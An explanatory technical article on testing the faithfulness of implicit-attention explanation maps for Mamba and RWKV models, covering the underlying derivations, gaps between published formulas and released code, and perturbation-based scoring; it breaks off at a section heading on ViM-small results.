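# Testing the faithfulness of implicit attention explanations for Mamba and RWKV models

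## What is being tested, and on which models

Mamba and RWKV are neural networks that process a sequence one token at a time, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, and carry a running memory from each token to the next. They are alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and lack its central component, the attention layer, which computes an explicit weight for every pair of tokens. In 2024, researchers showed how to rearrange the arithmetic inside Mamba and RWKV into a table of such weights, called an implicit attention matrix. They use this matrix to draw explanation maps, which give each word or image patch one relevance score for a given prediction. Testing a map's faithfulness means checking how well its scores reflect what the model's output depended on.

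SST-2 is a collection of about 70,000 sentences from English film reviews, labelled positive or negative. One describes a scene "so disgusting" that viewers may struggle to keep their lunch down. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) ran this sentence through a Mamba classifier with 130 million parameters and scored its words with six methods. All six gave "disgusting" a positive score, but the paper's own method highlights mainly "so" and "disgusting", while several of the others highlight much of the sentence.

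It is hard to decide which of these maps to believe. They agree on "disgusting", but any English speaker would have picked that word without a model, so the mark may reflect how the classifier works or only the word's ordinary meaning in English.

### Memory in place of attention

In a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The attention layer compares one token's query with the keys of the others and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the weighted sum of the values. The model computes these weights as a matrix, so anyone with access to the model can read them. The number of weights grows with the square of the sequence length, so long inputs take a lot of computation.

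A recurrent model avoids the pairs. It keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the central step of Mamba, for a single channel of the input, as

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the state after it and $y_t$ the output. $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar{B}_t$ how much of the new token enters, and $C_t$ how the state feeds the output. Older state-space models, the family to which Mamba belongs, learned these quantities in training and then applied the same ones at every step. Mamba computes them afresh from each token. One token can leave the memory nearly intact and another can all but erase it, and this is what "input-dependent forgetting" refers to.

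Suppose the state is a single number, "disgusting" adds 1 to it, and the state retains 90 per cent of its value at each of the next three tokens. Then 0.73 of the original contribution remains. If the state retains only 10 per cent at one of those tokens, 0.08 remains. A word's influence on a later output therefore depends on every word in between, and the entries of the implicit attention matrix contain such products of the fractions retained.

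Before the recurrent step, a short convolution blends each token with a few of its predecessors, and an activation function is applied to the result. A parallel branch computes a gate that multiplies the recurrent step's output, so it can amplify or mute that output. A full-layer matrix includes all these parts, while an S6-only matrix, named after the technical term for the recurrent step, covers that step alone. Each channel has its own matrix, and a tiny Mamba-type vision model has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 attention heads in a transformer of similar size. All these matrices have to be reduced to one score per token.

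*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) describes how RWKV reaches a similar result by another route. RWKV's output at each token is a weighted average over the tokens so far, multiplied by a gate. A token's weight depends on its key, a quantity computed from that token and the one before it, and shrinks by a constant factor with each step into the past. The current token gets a separate bonus. In this form of RWKV, the keys and the gate depend on the input, but the decay rate is a learned constant. An old token with a large key can still outweigh a recent one with a small key, because the weight grows exponentially with the key. For example, if decay over ten steps cuts a weight to 37 per cent, a key larger by 1 restores it in full.

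### Images, patches and the token that carries the prediction

ViM, the model introduced in *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), turns an image, which has no natural reading order, into a sequence of tokens. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens. A position code added to each token marks the patch's position in the image. Every layer then processes the sequence forwards and backwards and adds the two results.

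ViM adds a classification (CLS) token to this sequence, which corresponds to no part of the image. The token starts as a learned vector and collects information from the patches layer by layer. Its final state is the only input to the classifier that names the object, so explaining a prediction means tracing what information reached the CLS token. Ali and colleagues take this token's row of the combined matrix, arrange its scores in the grid of the patches, and interpolate the grid to the size of the image. The smooth heat maps in print are therefore based on only a couple of hundred numbers, and interpolation produces their fine contours.

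The position of the CLS token in the sequence matters when reading a map. Zhu and colleagues put the token first in their equations. Ali and colleagues put it at the end in their rollout derivation, but their plots show models with the token first or in the middle. In those plots, which also appear in the conference version (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025), patches near the CLS token have more influence on it, on average over the test images. A bright spot near the token may therefore be partly due to the layout of the sequence and not only to the content of the patch. The map may still be faithful, since the model may really rely more on those patches. But a person looking at a single map can't tell how much of the brightness comes from the patch's position and how much from its content.

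Most language models of this kind have no CLS token. They read from left to right, so only the state at the last token can reflect the whole text, and the prediction comes from that state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore use the last token's row of the attention matrix to draw attention-based maps for text. Wolf and colleagues instead append a CLS token to every review when they fine-tune text classifiers.

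The models in these experiments are small by current standards. For images, both research groups use the small version of ViM, trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For text, they use Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wolf and colleagues also test an RWKV model with 430 million. Ali and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that nobody has verified their approach on much larger models, and that larger Mamba models were not available when they did the work.

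### Convincing maps and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. In practice, people find an attention map convincing when it agrees with what they expect to matter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

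It is easy to build a map that is plausible but not faithful. For example, a program could colour every word of a review that appears in a list of emotive words, without ever using the classifier. In the sentence about the lunch it would colour "disgusting", and most readers would find that convincing. But the map would look the same if the classifier had decided by the length of the sentence, or at random.

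Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because they suspect an error when they see punctuation marked, yet the marks have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Better user decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Confusing the two can do harm when the stakes are high. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

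A map can also be faithful without looking convincing. In one ImageNet photograph, the map from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues highlights a watermark in Chinese characters, which the other methods miss or highlight only in part. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model had picked up a spurious cue. They may well be right, but the map alone doesn't prove it, since a faulty map could also highlight an odd place. To find out, one would have to cover the watermark and see whether the prediction changes.

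Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of how good an explanation looks nor human-supplied labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. If a model classifies a boar as a dog because of the grass around it, a faithful map highlights the grass, but that map would score poorly if it were compared with the boar's outline.

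These worries also apply to implicit attention, even though its weights come from the model's own arithmetic. For Mamba's recurrent step, multiplying the inputs by the matrix gives the outputs exactly. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, and they give the example of attention weights in earlier models, whose faithfulness was questioned by later work. The Mamba matrices leave at least two gaps. The weights are computed from the input, so changing one word also changes the weights of other words. The finished map also averages over hundreds of channels and combines many layers, and the exact result for the recurrent step doesn't cover either operation.

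A map with one score per token is also limited in what it can express, because it assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. Even "so disgusting" does not fit it well, since "so" does little by itself and depends on the word after it for its effect. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, and to ask whether a map is faithful enough for a given model and task. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

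### Who built the maps, and how one tests them

Two groups did most of this research. At Tel Aviv University, Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf released the first paper on Mamba's hidden attention in March 2024. It presents the S6-only matrix and two kinds of map built on it. One adapts attention rollout, a transformer method that multiplies the matrices of successive layers. The other, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients, so the map depends on the class in question. Within the year, the same three researchers presented the full-layer matrix and extended the idea to RWKV and several other recurrent designs. The conference version of the first paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 meeting.

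Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Oliver Eberle in Berlin published MambaLRP in 2024, after the first Tel Aviv paper. Their method passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs without using attention matrices. It has special rules for the parts of Mamba where the total would otherwise change. They object that attention-based maps inherit the known weaknesses of attention as an explanation. Eberle, Montavon and Müller had written a 2022 paper on relevance propagation in transformers with Ali and Wolf of the Tel Aviv group.

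The Berlin group finds that its method, MambaLRP, outperforms both attention-based maps when inputs are masked in order of relevance. In their 2025 version, Ali and colleagues find that their Mamba-Attribution outperforms MambaLRP when maps are compared with the outlines of objects. Both findings can be true because the two tests measure different things.

A tester therefore has to take them one at a time. The most direct test of a map is to mask the input in the order of the map's scores. If the scores are right, performance should collapse early when the top-ranked patches or words are masked first, and hold up when the bottom-ranked ones are. The map can also be compared with outlines that people have drawn around objects, though by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Simpler methods such as gradient times input, which multiplies each input value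 by the output's sensitivity to it, have to go through the same tests, since a more elaborate map is hardly worth the trouble if it can't beat them.

The masking itself also needs checking, because an image full of black squares is unlike the images used in training, and the model's accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Ali and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where accuracy under masking tended to be lower for Mamba than for the transformer, whether they masked the relevant or the irrelevant patches first. They suggest repeating the test with blurred patches. For text, another option is to plant the answer at a known place in a long document and check whether the map highlights it, though the model may still have taken the answer from a different sentence.

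## Building an explanation map from implicit attention matrices

Every explanation map of this kind is built from a large set of matrices, one for each channel in each layer. The first step is to compute the weights in these matrices, which is mostly exact algebra. The weights are then reduced to one score per token. This requires several choices that the algebra doesn't settle, so two people can produce different maps from the same model and input.

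### Unrolling the recurrence

Mamba's memory starts empty, so after the first token the state holds only what that token put in, $h_1 = \bar{B}_1 x_1$. The second step shrinks this by $\bar{A}_2$ and adds the new token, which gives $h_2 = \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2$. Every later step multiplies the older terms by one more factor. Ali and colleagues carry the substitution through to token $i$ and read off the weight of token $j$ in the output there:

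$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k \Big) \bar{B}_j \qquad (j \le i)$$

Here $\bar{B}_j$ is how strongly token $j$ entered the memory, and the product is the fraction of that contribution that remains at token $i$. When $j = i$, the product is empty, so the weight is $C_i \bar{B}_i$. Entries with $j > i$ are zero because a later token can't influence an earlier output. These weights make up the S6-only matrix.

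Take three tokens and a state that is a single number. Let the retained fractions be $a_2 = 0.5$ and $a_3 = 0.8$, the entry strengths $b = (1, 2, 1)$, and $c = 1$ throughout. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.4 in the last row is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1$, and the 1.6 is $0.8 \times 2$. With inputs $x = (3, 1, 2)$, the last row gives an output of $0.4 \times 3 + 1.6 \times 1 + 1.0 \times 2 = 4.8$. The recurrence gives the same number. Its state is 3 after the first token, $0.5 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 3.5$ after the second, and $0.8 \times 3.5 + 2 = 4.8$ after the third.

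The three terms in that sum are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the third token contributed most to the output. But the second token has the largest weight, because $x_3$ is twice as large as $x_2$ and the third token therefore contributes more with a smaller weight. A map drawn from the matrix alone uses only the weights, so it would rank the second token first. Maps drawn from a transformer's attention weights have the same limitation, since they leave out the values that the weights multiply.

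In a real Mamba layer, each channel's state has several coordinates that decay separately, and the weight is the sum of one such product for each coordinate. Mamba computes the retained fraction as $\bar{A}_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$ and the entry strength as $\bar{B}_j = \Delta_j B_j$, where $\Delta$ is a positive step size that depends on the token. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so how much of an old token remains depends on the total step size of all the tokens since. Ali and colleagues point out that only $A$ and $\Delta$ differ between channels, while all channels share the projections that produce $B$ and $C$. The matrices of one layer therefore follow a common pattern, so averaging hundreds of them is a little less drastic.

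The published matrices omit $D$, a learned parameter in the Mamba code that Ali and colleagues built on. The model multiplies the current input by $D$ and adds the result directly to the output. Including $D$ would change only the diagonal of the S6-only matrix, which holds the weight of each token in its own output.

### Adding the convolution, activation and gate

The S6-only matrix applies to numbers that have already passed through the short convolution and the activation. Its column for token $j$ therefore refers to a blend of token $j$ and up to three tokens before it, because the convolution in the released code spans at most four. Wolf and colleagues extend the matrix to cover these steps and the gate. For one channel, with the activation and gate held at the values they take for the input in question, the full-layer matrix is

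$$H = W \, \hat{\alpha} \, Z \, M$$

The operations apply from right to left. $M$ is the convolution, written as a matrix whose rows contain shifted copies of the same short filter. $Z$ is the activation. Mamba uses SiLU, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid, so $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of factors between 0 and 1. $\hat{\alpha}$ is the S6-only matrix, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the gate's value for each output token.

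The convolution and the activation affect the ranking of tokens in different ways. The convolution moves weight between neighbouring tokens. Ignoring the activation, a filter that takes 0.7 of the current token and 0.3 of the previous one changes the row (0.4, 1.6, 1.0) to (0.76, 1.42, 0.70), which moves token 1 from last place to second, ahead of token 3. The activation rescales columns. If its factor is 0.2 for token 2 and 1 for the others, the same original row becomes (0.4, 0.32, 1.0), and token 2 drops from first place to last.

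The gate multiplies every weight that feeds a given output by the same number, so a positive gate can't change the order of the tokens within a channel. SiLU can also dip to about −0.28, and a negative gate flips every sign in the row but keeps the order by absolute value. The gate affects the map only when the channels are combined. Suppose one channel has the row (0.4, 1.6, 1.0) and another has (2.0, 0.2, 0.1). Their plain average is (1.2, 0.9, 0.55), which ranks token 1 first. If the gate is 1 in the first channel and 0.1 in the second, the average becomes (0.30, 0.81, 0.505), and token 2 ranks first. The gate cuts the second channel's weights to a tenth, while an average of S6-only matrices counts them in full.

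"Full-layer" is a slight overstatement, because Wolf and colleagues drop all biases and the linear layers at the entrance and exit of the block. They argue that these layers mix channels and not tokens, like the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which attention maps also omit. That holds for a single channel, but the exit layer also determines how much each channel counts for the rest of the network. Without it, a channel that the exit layer multiplies by almost zero still has an equal share in the average, which is a version of the problem that the gate solves.

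For Mamba-2, a later version of the architecture, Wolf and colleagues add another diagonal matrix on the left for the normalisation step that follows the gate. This matrix also scales rows, so it changes the balance between groups of channels but not the ranking of tokens within a group. Their ablations, which score maps with one part left out, suggest that the convolution and gate matter far more than the activation.

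Both kinds of matrix treat the weights as fixed for a given input, so if a token affects the output only by changing other tokens' weights, its own column does not show that effect.

### The RWKV weights

RWKV computes its weighted average with an operator called WKV. In the simplified form that Wolf and colleagues use, the operator's output at token $t$ in one channel is

$$\mathrm{wkv}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} e^{-(t-1-j)w + k_j} \, v_j + e^{u + k_t} \, v_t}{\sum_{m=1}^{t-1} e^{-(t-1-m)w + k_m} + e^{u + k_t}}$$

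where $k$ is the key, $v$ the value, $w$ the decay rate and $u$ the bonus for the current token. The implicit attention weights are the factors in front of the values:

$$\hat{\alpha}_{t,j} = \frac{e^{-(t-1-j)w + k_j}}{N_t} \;\; (j < t), \qquad \hat{\alpha}_{t,t} = \frac{e^{u + k_t}}{N_t}$$

with $N_t$ for the denominator above. It is safer to derive the weights this way than to copy them from the paper, because the equation printed there mixes its indices. In the numerator for past tokens it has the key of the current token, $k_t$, where the formula needs the key of the past one.

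The difference can change a map. For example, suppose three tokens have keys 1, 0 and 0, the decay halves a weight at each step, and there is no bonus. At the third token, the numerators are $0.5 \times e = 1.36$ for token 1, 1 for token 2 (which has not decayed yet) and 1 for token 3. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With the printed indices, the numerators for the first two tokens would be 0.5 and 1, so token 2 would outrank token 1, because past tokens would differ only by their distance, whatever their keys.

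Wolf and colleagues include RWKV's gate, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and drop the final linear layer, which mixes the channels.

They also ignore part of RWKV's token shift, the step that blends each token with the one before it. RWKV applies the shift to the gate, keys and values, but the formula applies it only to the gate and keys and sets each value equal to the token itself. In the example, if every value were an even blend of a token and its predecessor, half of token 3's weight would belong to token 2, and token 3's share would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. The shift plays the same role as Mamba's convolution, and one could represent it the same way, by multiplying on the right by a banded matrix. Without this, the RWKV matrix is less complete than Mamba's full-layer matrix.

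The paper isn't clear about which version of RWKV it covers. Its overview of recent models names RWKV-6, but the checkpoint that Wolf and colleagues link for their text experiments is labelled RWKV-2, and the formula above has one fixed decay rate $w$ per channel. RWKV's developers titled their 2024 paper *Eagle and Finch: RWKV with Matrix-Valued States and Dynamic Recurrence*. A decay that changes with the input doesn't fit the formula. The unrolling should still work as long as the state remains a linear function of the values, but the decay would then enter as a product over the tokens in between, as in Mamba, and one would have to check the properties of the rows again.

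### Signs, row sums and averages

RWKV's weights are never negative because exponentials are positive, and each row sums to 1 before gating because $N_t$ is the sum of the numerators. After gating, each row sums to the gate's value, so it divides that total among the tokens. Averaging over channels gives a weighted average of the ungated rows, with the gates as weights.

Unlike a transformer's attention weights, Mamba's implicit weights can be negative, and their rows need not sum to 1. The retained fractions and step sizes are positive, but $B$ and $C$ come from linear projections that can have either sign, and no softmax normalizes the rows. Weights can therefore cancel when averaged over channels. A token with a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another gets an average of 0, although the token contributed to both channels. A channel with large weights also dominates the average even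 if it has little effect on the prediction, as in the gate example.

Both Tel Aviv papers plot the absolute values of Mamba's weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the plots don't show which weights are negative. Next to them are plots of transformer weights after a softmax. The matrices look similar, with some of the same diagonal bands, and Ali and colleagues take this as evidence of similar behaviour. Part of the resemblance may come from this way of plotting Mamba's weights, which makes a strongly negative weight look the same as a strongly positive one.

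### Choosing a row and combining the scans

An explanation map requires the implicit attention matrix row of the token used for the prediction. In a left-to-right model, that token must come last in the sequence.

ViM avoids this with its second scan. In the original token order, the forward scan's matrix has its non-zero entries on and below the diagonal, and the backward scan's matrix has them on and above it. Ali and colleagues add the two matrices for each channel, so every row covers the whole image. Their code notes link to the weights of the ViM version that has the CLS token in the middle, with 98 patches on either side. Since the patches run row by row in a 14 by 14 grid, the CLS token receives the upper half of the image through the forward scan and the lower half through the backward scan. If one scan's weights tend to be larger, its half of the map comes out brighter, because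 the matrices are added without being put on a common scale.

### Three ways to combine the layers

The simplest map, raw attention, averages the prediction token's row over channels within each layer, then averages the results over layers. Ali and colleagues report that averaging over layers worked best for this kind of map. Raw attention treats every layer as if it worked directly on the input. It therefore assigns all the information in a patch's token to the patch at that position, even though by the tenth layer the token already contains information from other patches.

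Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced for transformers in 2020, tries to follow this mixing. For each layer $\lambda$ it averages the matrices over the channels and adds the identity matrix:

$$\tilde{\alpha}^{\lambda} = I + \mathbb{E}_d \big[ \tilde{\alpha}^{\lambda, d} \big]$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which carries each token's vector past the layer unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers and takes the CLS token's row of the product.

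Consider a model with two layers, two patches and a CLS token at the end. In the first layer, patch 2 takes in patch 1 with a weight of 0.5. In the second, the CLS token takes in patch 2 with a weight of 0.6. All other weights are zero. The CLS row of the product is (0.3, 0.6, 1). Patch 1 receives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ for its indirect route through patch 2. Raw attention would give it a score of zero, because the CLS token takes nothing from it directly. The identity is necessary here too. Without it, the product would contain only routes that change token at every layer, and patch 2 would get nothing. The later layer's matrix must be on the left, since the opposite order would also give patch 1 a score of zero.

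For RWKV, the entries in the final row of the product can be read as shares that add up to 1, provided each row is divided by its sum. Every weight is non-negative, and each row sums to one plus the gate after adding the identity. Mamba's entries are harder to interpret because its weights can be negative, and two negative weights on the same route multiply to a positive one. That would be right for a single number that passed through both layers, but each entry is an average over hundreds of channels, and the sign of an average is a poor guide to what happened in any one channel.

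Neither of these maps depends on the class. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, each map is the same whether we use it to explain why the model favours "dog" or why it gives some probability to "cat".

Mamba-Attribution does depend on the class. Ali and colleagues adapted it from Transformer-Attribution, a 2021 method by Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Wolf. For every attention head, the transformer method multiplies two quantities entry by entry: a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, adds the identity and multiplies the layers together as rollout does. The Mamba version changes both factors:

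$$\tilde{\beta}^{\lambda} = I + \Big( \mathbb{E}_d \big[ \nabla \hat{y}'^{\lambda, d} \big] \odot \mathbb{E}_d \big[ \tilde{\alpha}^{\lambda, d} \big] \Big)^{+}$$

The method uses the implicit attention weights instead of the relevance scores, which Ali and colleagues found to give better maps. It takes the gradient with respect to $\hat{y}'$, the output of the Mamba block, so that the gradient also reflects the gate, which the S6-only matrix lacks. The plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The method then combines the layers as rollout does. Wolf and colleagues keep all three procedures but replace the S6-only matrix with the full-layer one.

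The formula averages the gradients and the weights over channels separately, then multiplies the two averages. Suppose there are two channels and the class score depends only on channel 1, so the gradients are 1 and 0, while a patch has weight only in channel 2, with weights of 0 and 2. Multiplying channel by channel correctly gives the patch a score of zero. But the averages are 0.5 and 1, so the formula gives it a score of 0.5. Multiplying channel by channel isn't a simple fix, because the linear layer at the end of the block has already mixed the channels by the time the gradient is taken.

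### How the released code applies the gradient

The published formula also does not specify how to multiply the gradient by the matrix. After averaging, the gradient has one number per token, while the matrix has one per pair of tokens, so the gradient at a token could multiply either that token's row or its column.

If the gradient multiplied rows, it would scale every weight in the CLS token's row by the same factor, as the gate does, and the ranking of the patches within that layer would not change. If it multiplies columns, each patch's weight is scaled by the gradient at that patch, which can reorder them. The derivative of the class score with respect to a weight $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$ differs from both. Since $y_i = \sum_j \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} x_j$, it is the gradient at the output token $i$ times the input $x_j$.

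The released code uses columns. A patch scores highly in a layer if the CLS token gives it a large weight and a change in the patch's own output at that layer would raise the class score. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it differs from the transformer method, which uses the gradient of the attention weight. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so the gradient of the class score with respect to any other token's final output is zero. If the code takes the gradient at the block's output, as the paper specifies, the last layer therefore adds nothing to the score of any patch.

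The code differs from the formula in several other respects:

| Step in Mamba-Attribution | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients across channels | mean | negatives set to zero, then maximum |
| Attention weights across channels | mean of signed weights | negatives set to zero, then mean |
| Scaling before multiplication | none | both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Layers in the product | all | the last 9 of 24 |
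| Rows after adding the identity | unchanged | divided by their sum |

Some of these changes avoid problems described above. Setting negative weights to zero before averaging stops channels from cancelling each other out, though it discards any effect those weights had. It also changes the result when both factors are negative. For example, a mean gradient of −2 and a mean weight of −0.5 multiply to 1, which the formula keeps.

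The code for plain rollout doesn't remove negative weights before dividing by the row sum, so the division can inflate weights or flip their signs. Suppose the CLS token's weights for two patches are 0.5 and −1.3, and its own entry after adding the identity is 1. The sum is 0.2, so division turns the row into (2.5, −6.5, 5). With −1.7 instead of −1.3, the sum is −0.2 and every sign flips, so the patch with the negative weight gets a large positive score. Neither paper reports how often real inputs produce sums this close to zero.

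A larger departure is that each channel appears to supply a single row of 197 weights, presumably the CLS token's, rather than a full 197 by 197 matrix. All three map functions read the same stored weights from each layer. The raw attention function averages these over channels and layers, removes the CLS token's entry and returns the rest for display as a 14 by 14 grid, which works only if each channel supplies a single row. When the rollout function adds the identity matrix to such a row, the software copies the row into every row of the matrix without warning. Every patch then appears to attend to the others exactly as the CLS token does.

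With identical rows, the product of the layers collapses to something much simpler. If $r_\lambda$ is the row from layer $\lambda$ and $S_\lambda$ the sum of its entries, the patch scores are a weighted sum of the rows:

$$\rho = \sum_{\lambda} \frac{r_\lambda}{\prod_{\mu \le \lambda} (1 + S_\mu)}$$

where both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ run over the nine layers in use. Indirect routes disappear. In the two-layer example, patch 1 would score zero, as it does in raw attention, because the CLS token has no direct weight on it in either layer. When the row sums are positive, the earliest of the nine layers also counts most. If every row summed to 1, the first of them would have a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and the last 1/512. Mamba-Attribution goes through the same function, so the same holds for its rows after the gradient has rescaled them. On this reading of the code, the difference between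 its raw attention and its rollout is mainly a matter of how much each layer counts.

The last steps are the same for all three maps. The code removes the CLS token's own entry and sets any remaining negative scores to zero, so a patch with a strongly negative score gets the same value as one that had no influence. It then enlarges the patch grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Every map therefore has a spot of full brightness, even if all its weights were small, and brightness can't be compared between maps. Text needs no interpolation, and each token's score can colour the token directly.

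The repository contains a notebook that draws these maps for single images but no script for the masking tests, so it is unclear whether the published scores were computed from the maps the formulas describe or the maps this code produces.

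## Scoring a map on images by masking pixels in order of relevance

Ali et al. and Wolf et al. scored their maps by blacking out parts of each image and measuring how often the model still classified it correctly. This method doesn't require anyone to judge where the object is or whether the map looks sensible.

### Running the test

An experimenter needs a classifier, a set of labelled images and a finished map for each image. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the test goes as follows:

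1. Sort the 50,176 pixels of an image by their score in the map.
2. Set the top 10% (about 5,018 pixels) to black, run the classifier on the result and record whether its first choice is correct.
3. Do the same with the top 20%, the top 30% and so on up to 90%.
4. Repeat for every image in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000, and compute the share of correct first choices at each level of masking. This share is the top-1 accuracy.
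5. Plot accuracy against the share of pixels masked and take the area under the curve (AUC).
6. Reverse the sort order and go through steps 2 to 5 again.

The first pass is called positive perturbation and the reversed pass negative perturbation. A good map has a low area under the curve in the first and a high area in the second. Ali and colleagues mask between 10% and 90% of the pixels but don't state the step size. With steps of ten percentage points, testing one kind of map on one model takes 900,000 runs of the classifier.

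The sort keeps only the order of the scores. Three patches with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 go black in the same order as three with scores of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, although the first map gives its top patch far more relevance relative to the others. Rescaling a map's brightness to run from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't change the result. The test also keeps the original ranking throughout the masking, even though a half-blackened image has different implicit attention weights from the original.

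The test masks individual interpolated pixels rather than whole patches. The first 10% covers an area of about 20 patches, but its edges usually cut through patches, so the classifier receives some that are partly black. Pixels can also tie at the bottom of the ranking because the released code sets negative scores to zero. The sorting routine then orders the tied pixels arbitrarily, which affects the early part of the negative curve.

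Positive and negative perturbation both measure how well the classifier can recognise an image from part of it. After 30% masking, the positive test leaves the 70% of the image that the map ranks lowest, while the negative test leaves the 70% it ranks highest. If a map's scores are random, the two curves should coincide, apart from noise, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

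Both Mamba papers take the procedure from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2021 paper on Transformer-Attribution. Wojciech Samek and colleagues had already masked pixels in order of relevance in a 2017 paper to compare heat maps for image classifiers. Chefer and Wolf have since proposed a different measure, with Cohen, in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025).

### From nine accuracies to one number

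Suppose the positive test gives accuracies of 60, 40, 25, 15, 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1 per cent at the nine levels of masking. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas below them. With steps of 0.1, this amounts to giving the two end points half weight:

$$0.1 \times \left( \tfrac{60}{2} + 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \right) = 13.25$$

Only 1.75 of the 13.25 comes from the part of the curve beyond 50% masking, because accuracy is already low by then. The positive score therefore depends mostly on the upper half of the ranking, and the order of the lower half has very little effect on it.

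Suppose the reversed order gives 79, 77, 74, 70, 64, 55, 43, 28 and 12 per cent. The area under this negative curve is 45.65, and the perturbation gap, the negative area minus the positive one, is 32.4. The curve falls slowly because the pixels the classifier relies on remain visible until late. If the map had wrongly ranked an important patch among the least relevant, that patch would have gone black at the first step and stayed black for the rest of the test.

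An area of 13.25 corresponds to an average accuracy of 16.6%, because the curve covers only 0.8 of the horizontal axis (13.25 / 0.8 = 16.6). Some software would report 16.6 instead, and neither Mamba paper states which convention its scores follow. Other papers use a different range. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024), which is about transformers, removes pixels in steps of 5% from 0% to 100%. If our imaginary classifier has an accuracy of 80% on unmasked images and 0.1% on fully black ones, extending the example curve to the full range raises its area to 20.3. The same map on the same model would thus score 13.25, 16.6 or 20.3 depending on the definition, so one can't compare AUCs from different papers without checking how each defined it.

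It is also unclear which answer counts as correct. The captions in the Mamba papers describe the scores as being "for the predicted class", which could mean the class that the map explains or the class used to check the model's answers on masked images. According to its notes, the Mamba code is heavily based on the code from the 2021 transformer paper. Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch Implementation of Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* reproduces the instructions for that earlier code, which split the test into two commands. The first draws the maps and lets the user choose between the true class and the model's top class. The second masks the pixels, and its documented options set the method and the direction of masking. This suggests that "predicted" describes the maps and that accuracy still refers to the true label, as top-1 accuracy normally does, but the instructions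 do not describe how the second command counts a correct answer.

This affects how high a score can go. Ali and colleagues used ViM-small, which has an accuracy of 80.5% on unmasked images. If masking never improves accuracy, the highest possible AUC for this model is:

| | Correct means the true label | Correct means the model's original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain area | 64.4 | 80 |
| Area divided by 0.8 | 80.5 | 100 |

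The best negative AUC in either paper is 51.31, which is 80% of the highest possible score in the top left cell and 51% in the bottom right one. All the published scores fit under all four ceilings, so we can't tell from them which convention applies. The division doesn't change the order of the maps, but it does affect any claim about how close a map comes to the highest possible score.

If "correct" means matching the true label, the 19.5% of images that ViM-small misclassifies before any masking add nothing to either curve, unless masking happens to correct the answer. The test would then measure almost nothing about maps for wrong predictions, which are the maps a person debugging a classifier most wants. Comparing the model's answers on masked images with its original answers would include these images in the test.

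Top-1 accuracy is also coarse because it ignores changes in confidence that leave the top prediction the same. If masking lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.4 while every other class stays below 0.3, the model still predicts "dog" and the accuracy curve doesn't change. A variant of the test detects such changes by tracking the class's output score instead.

### The scores for ViM-small

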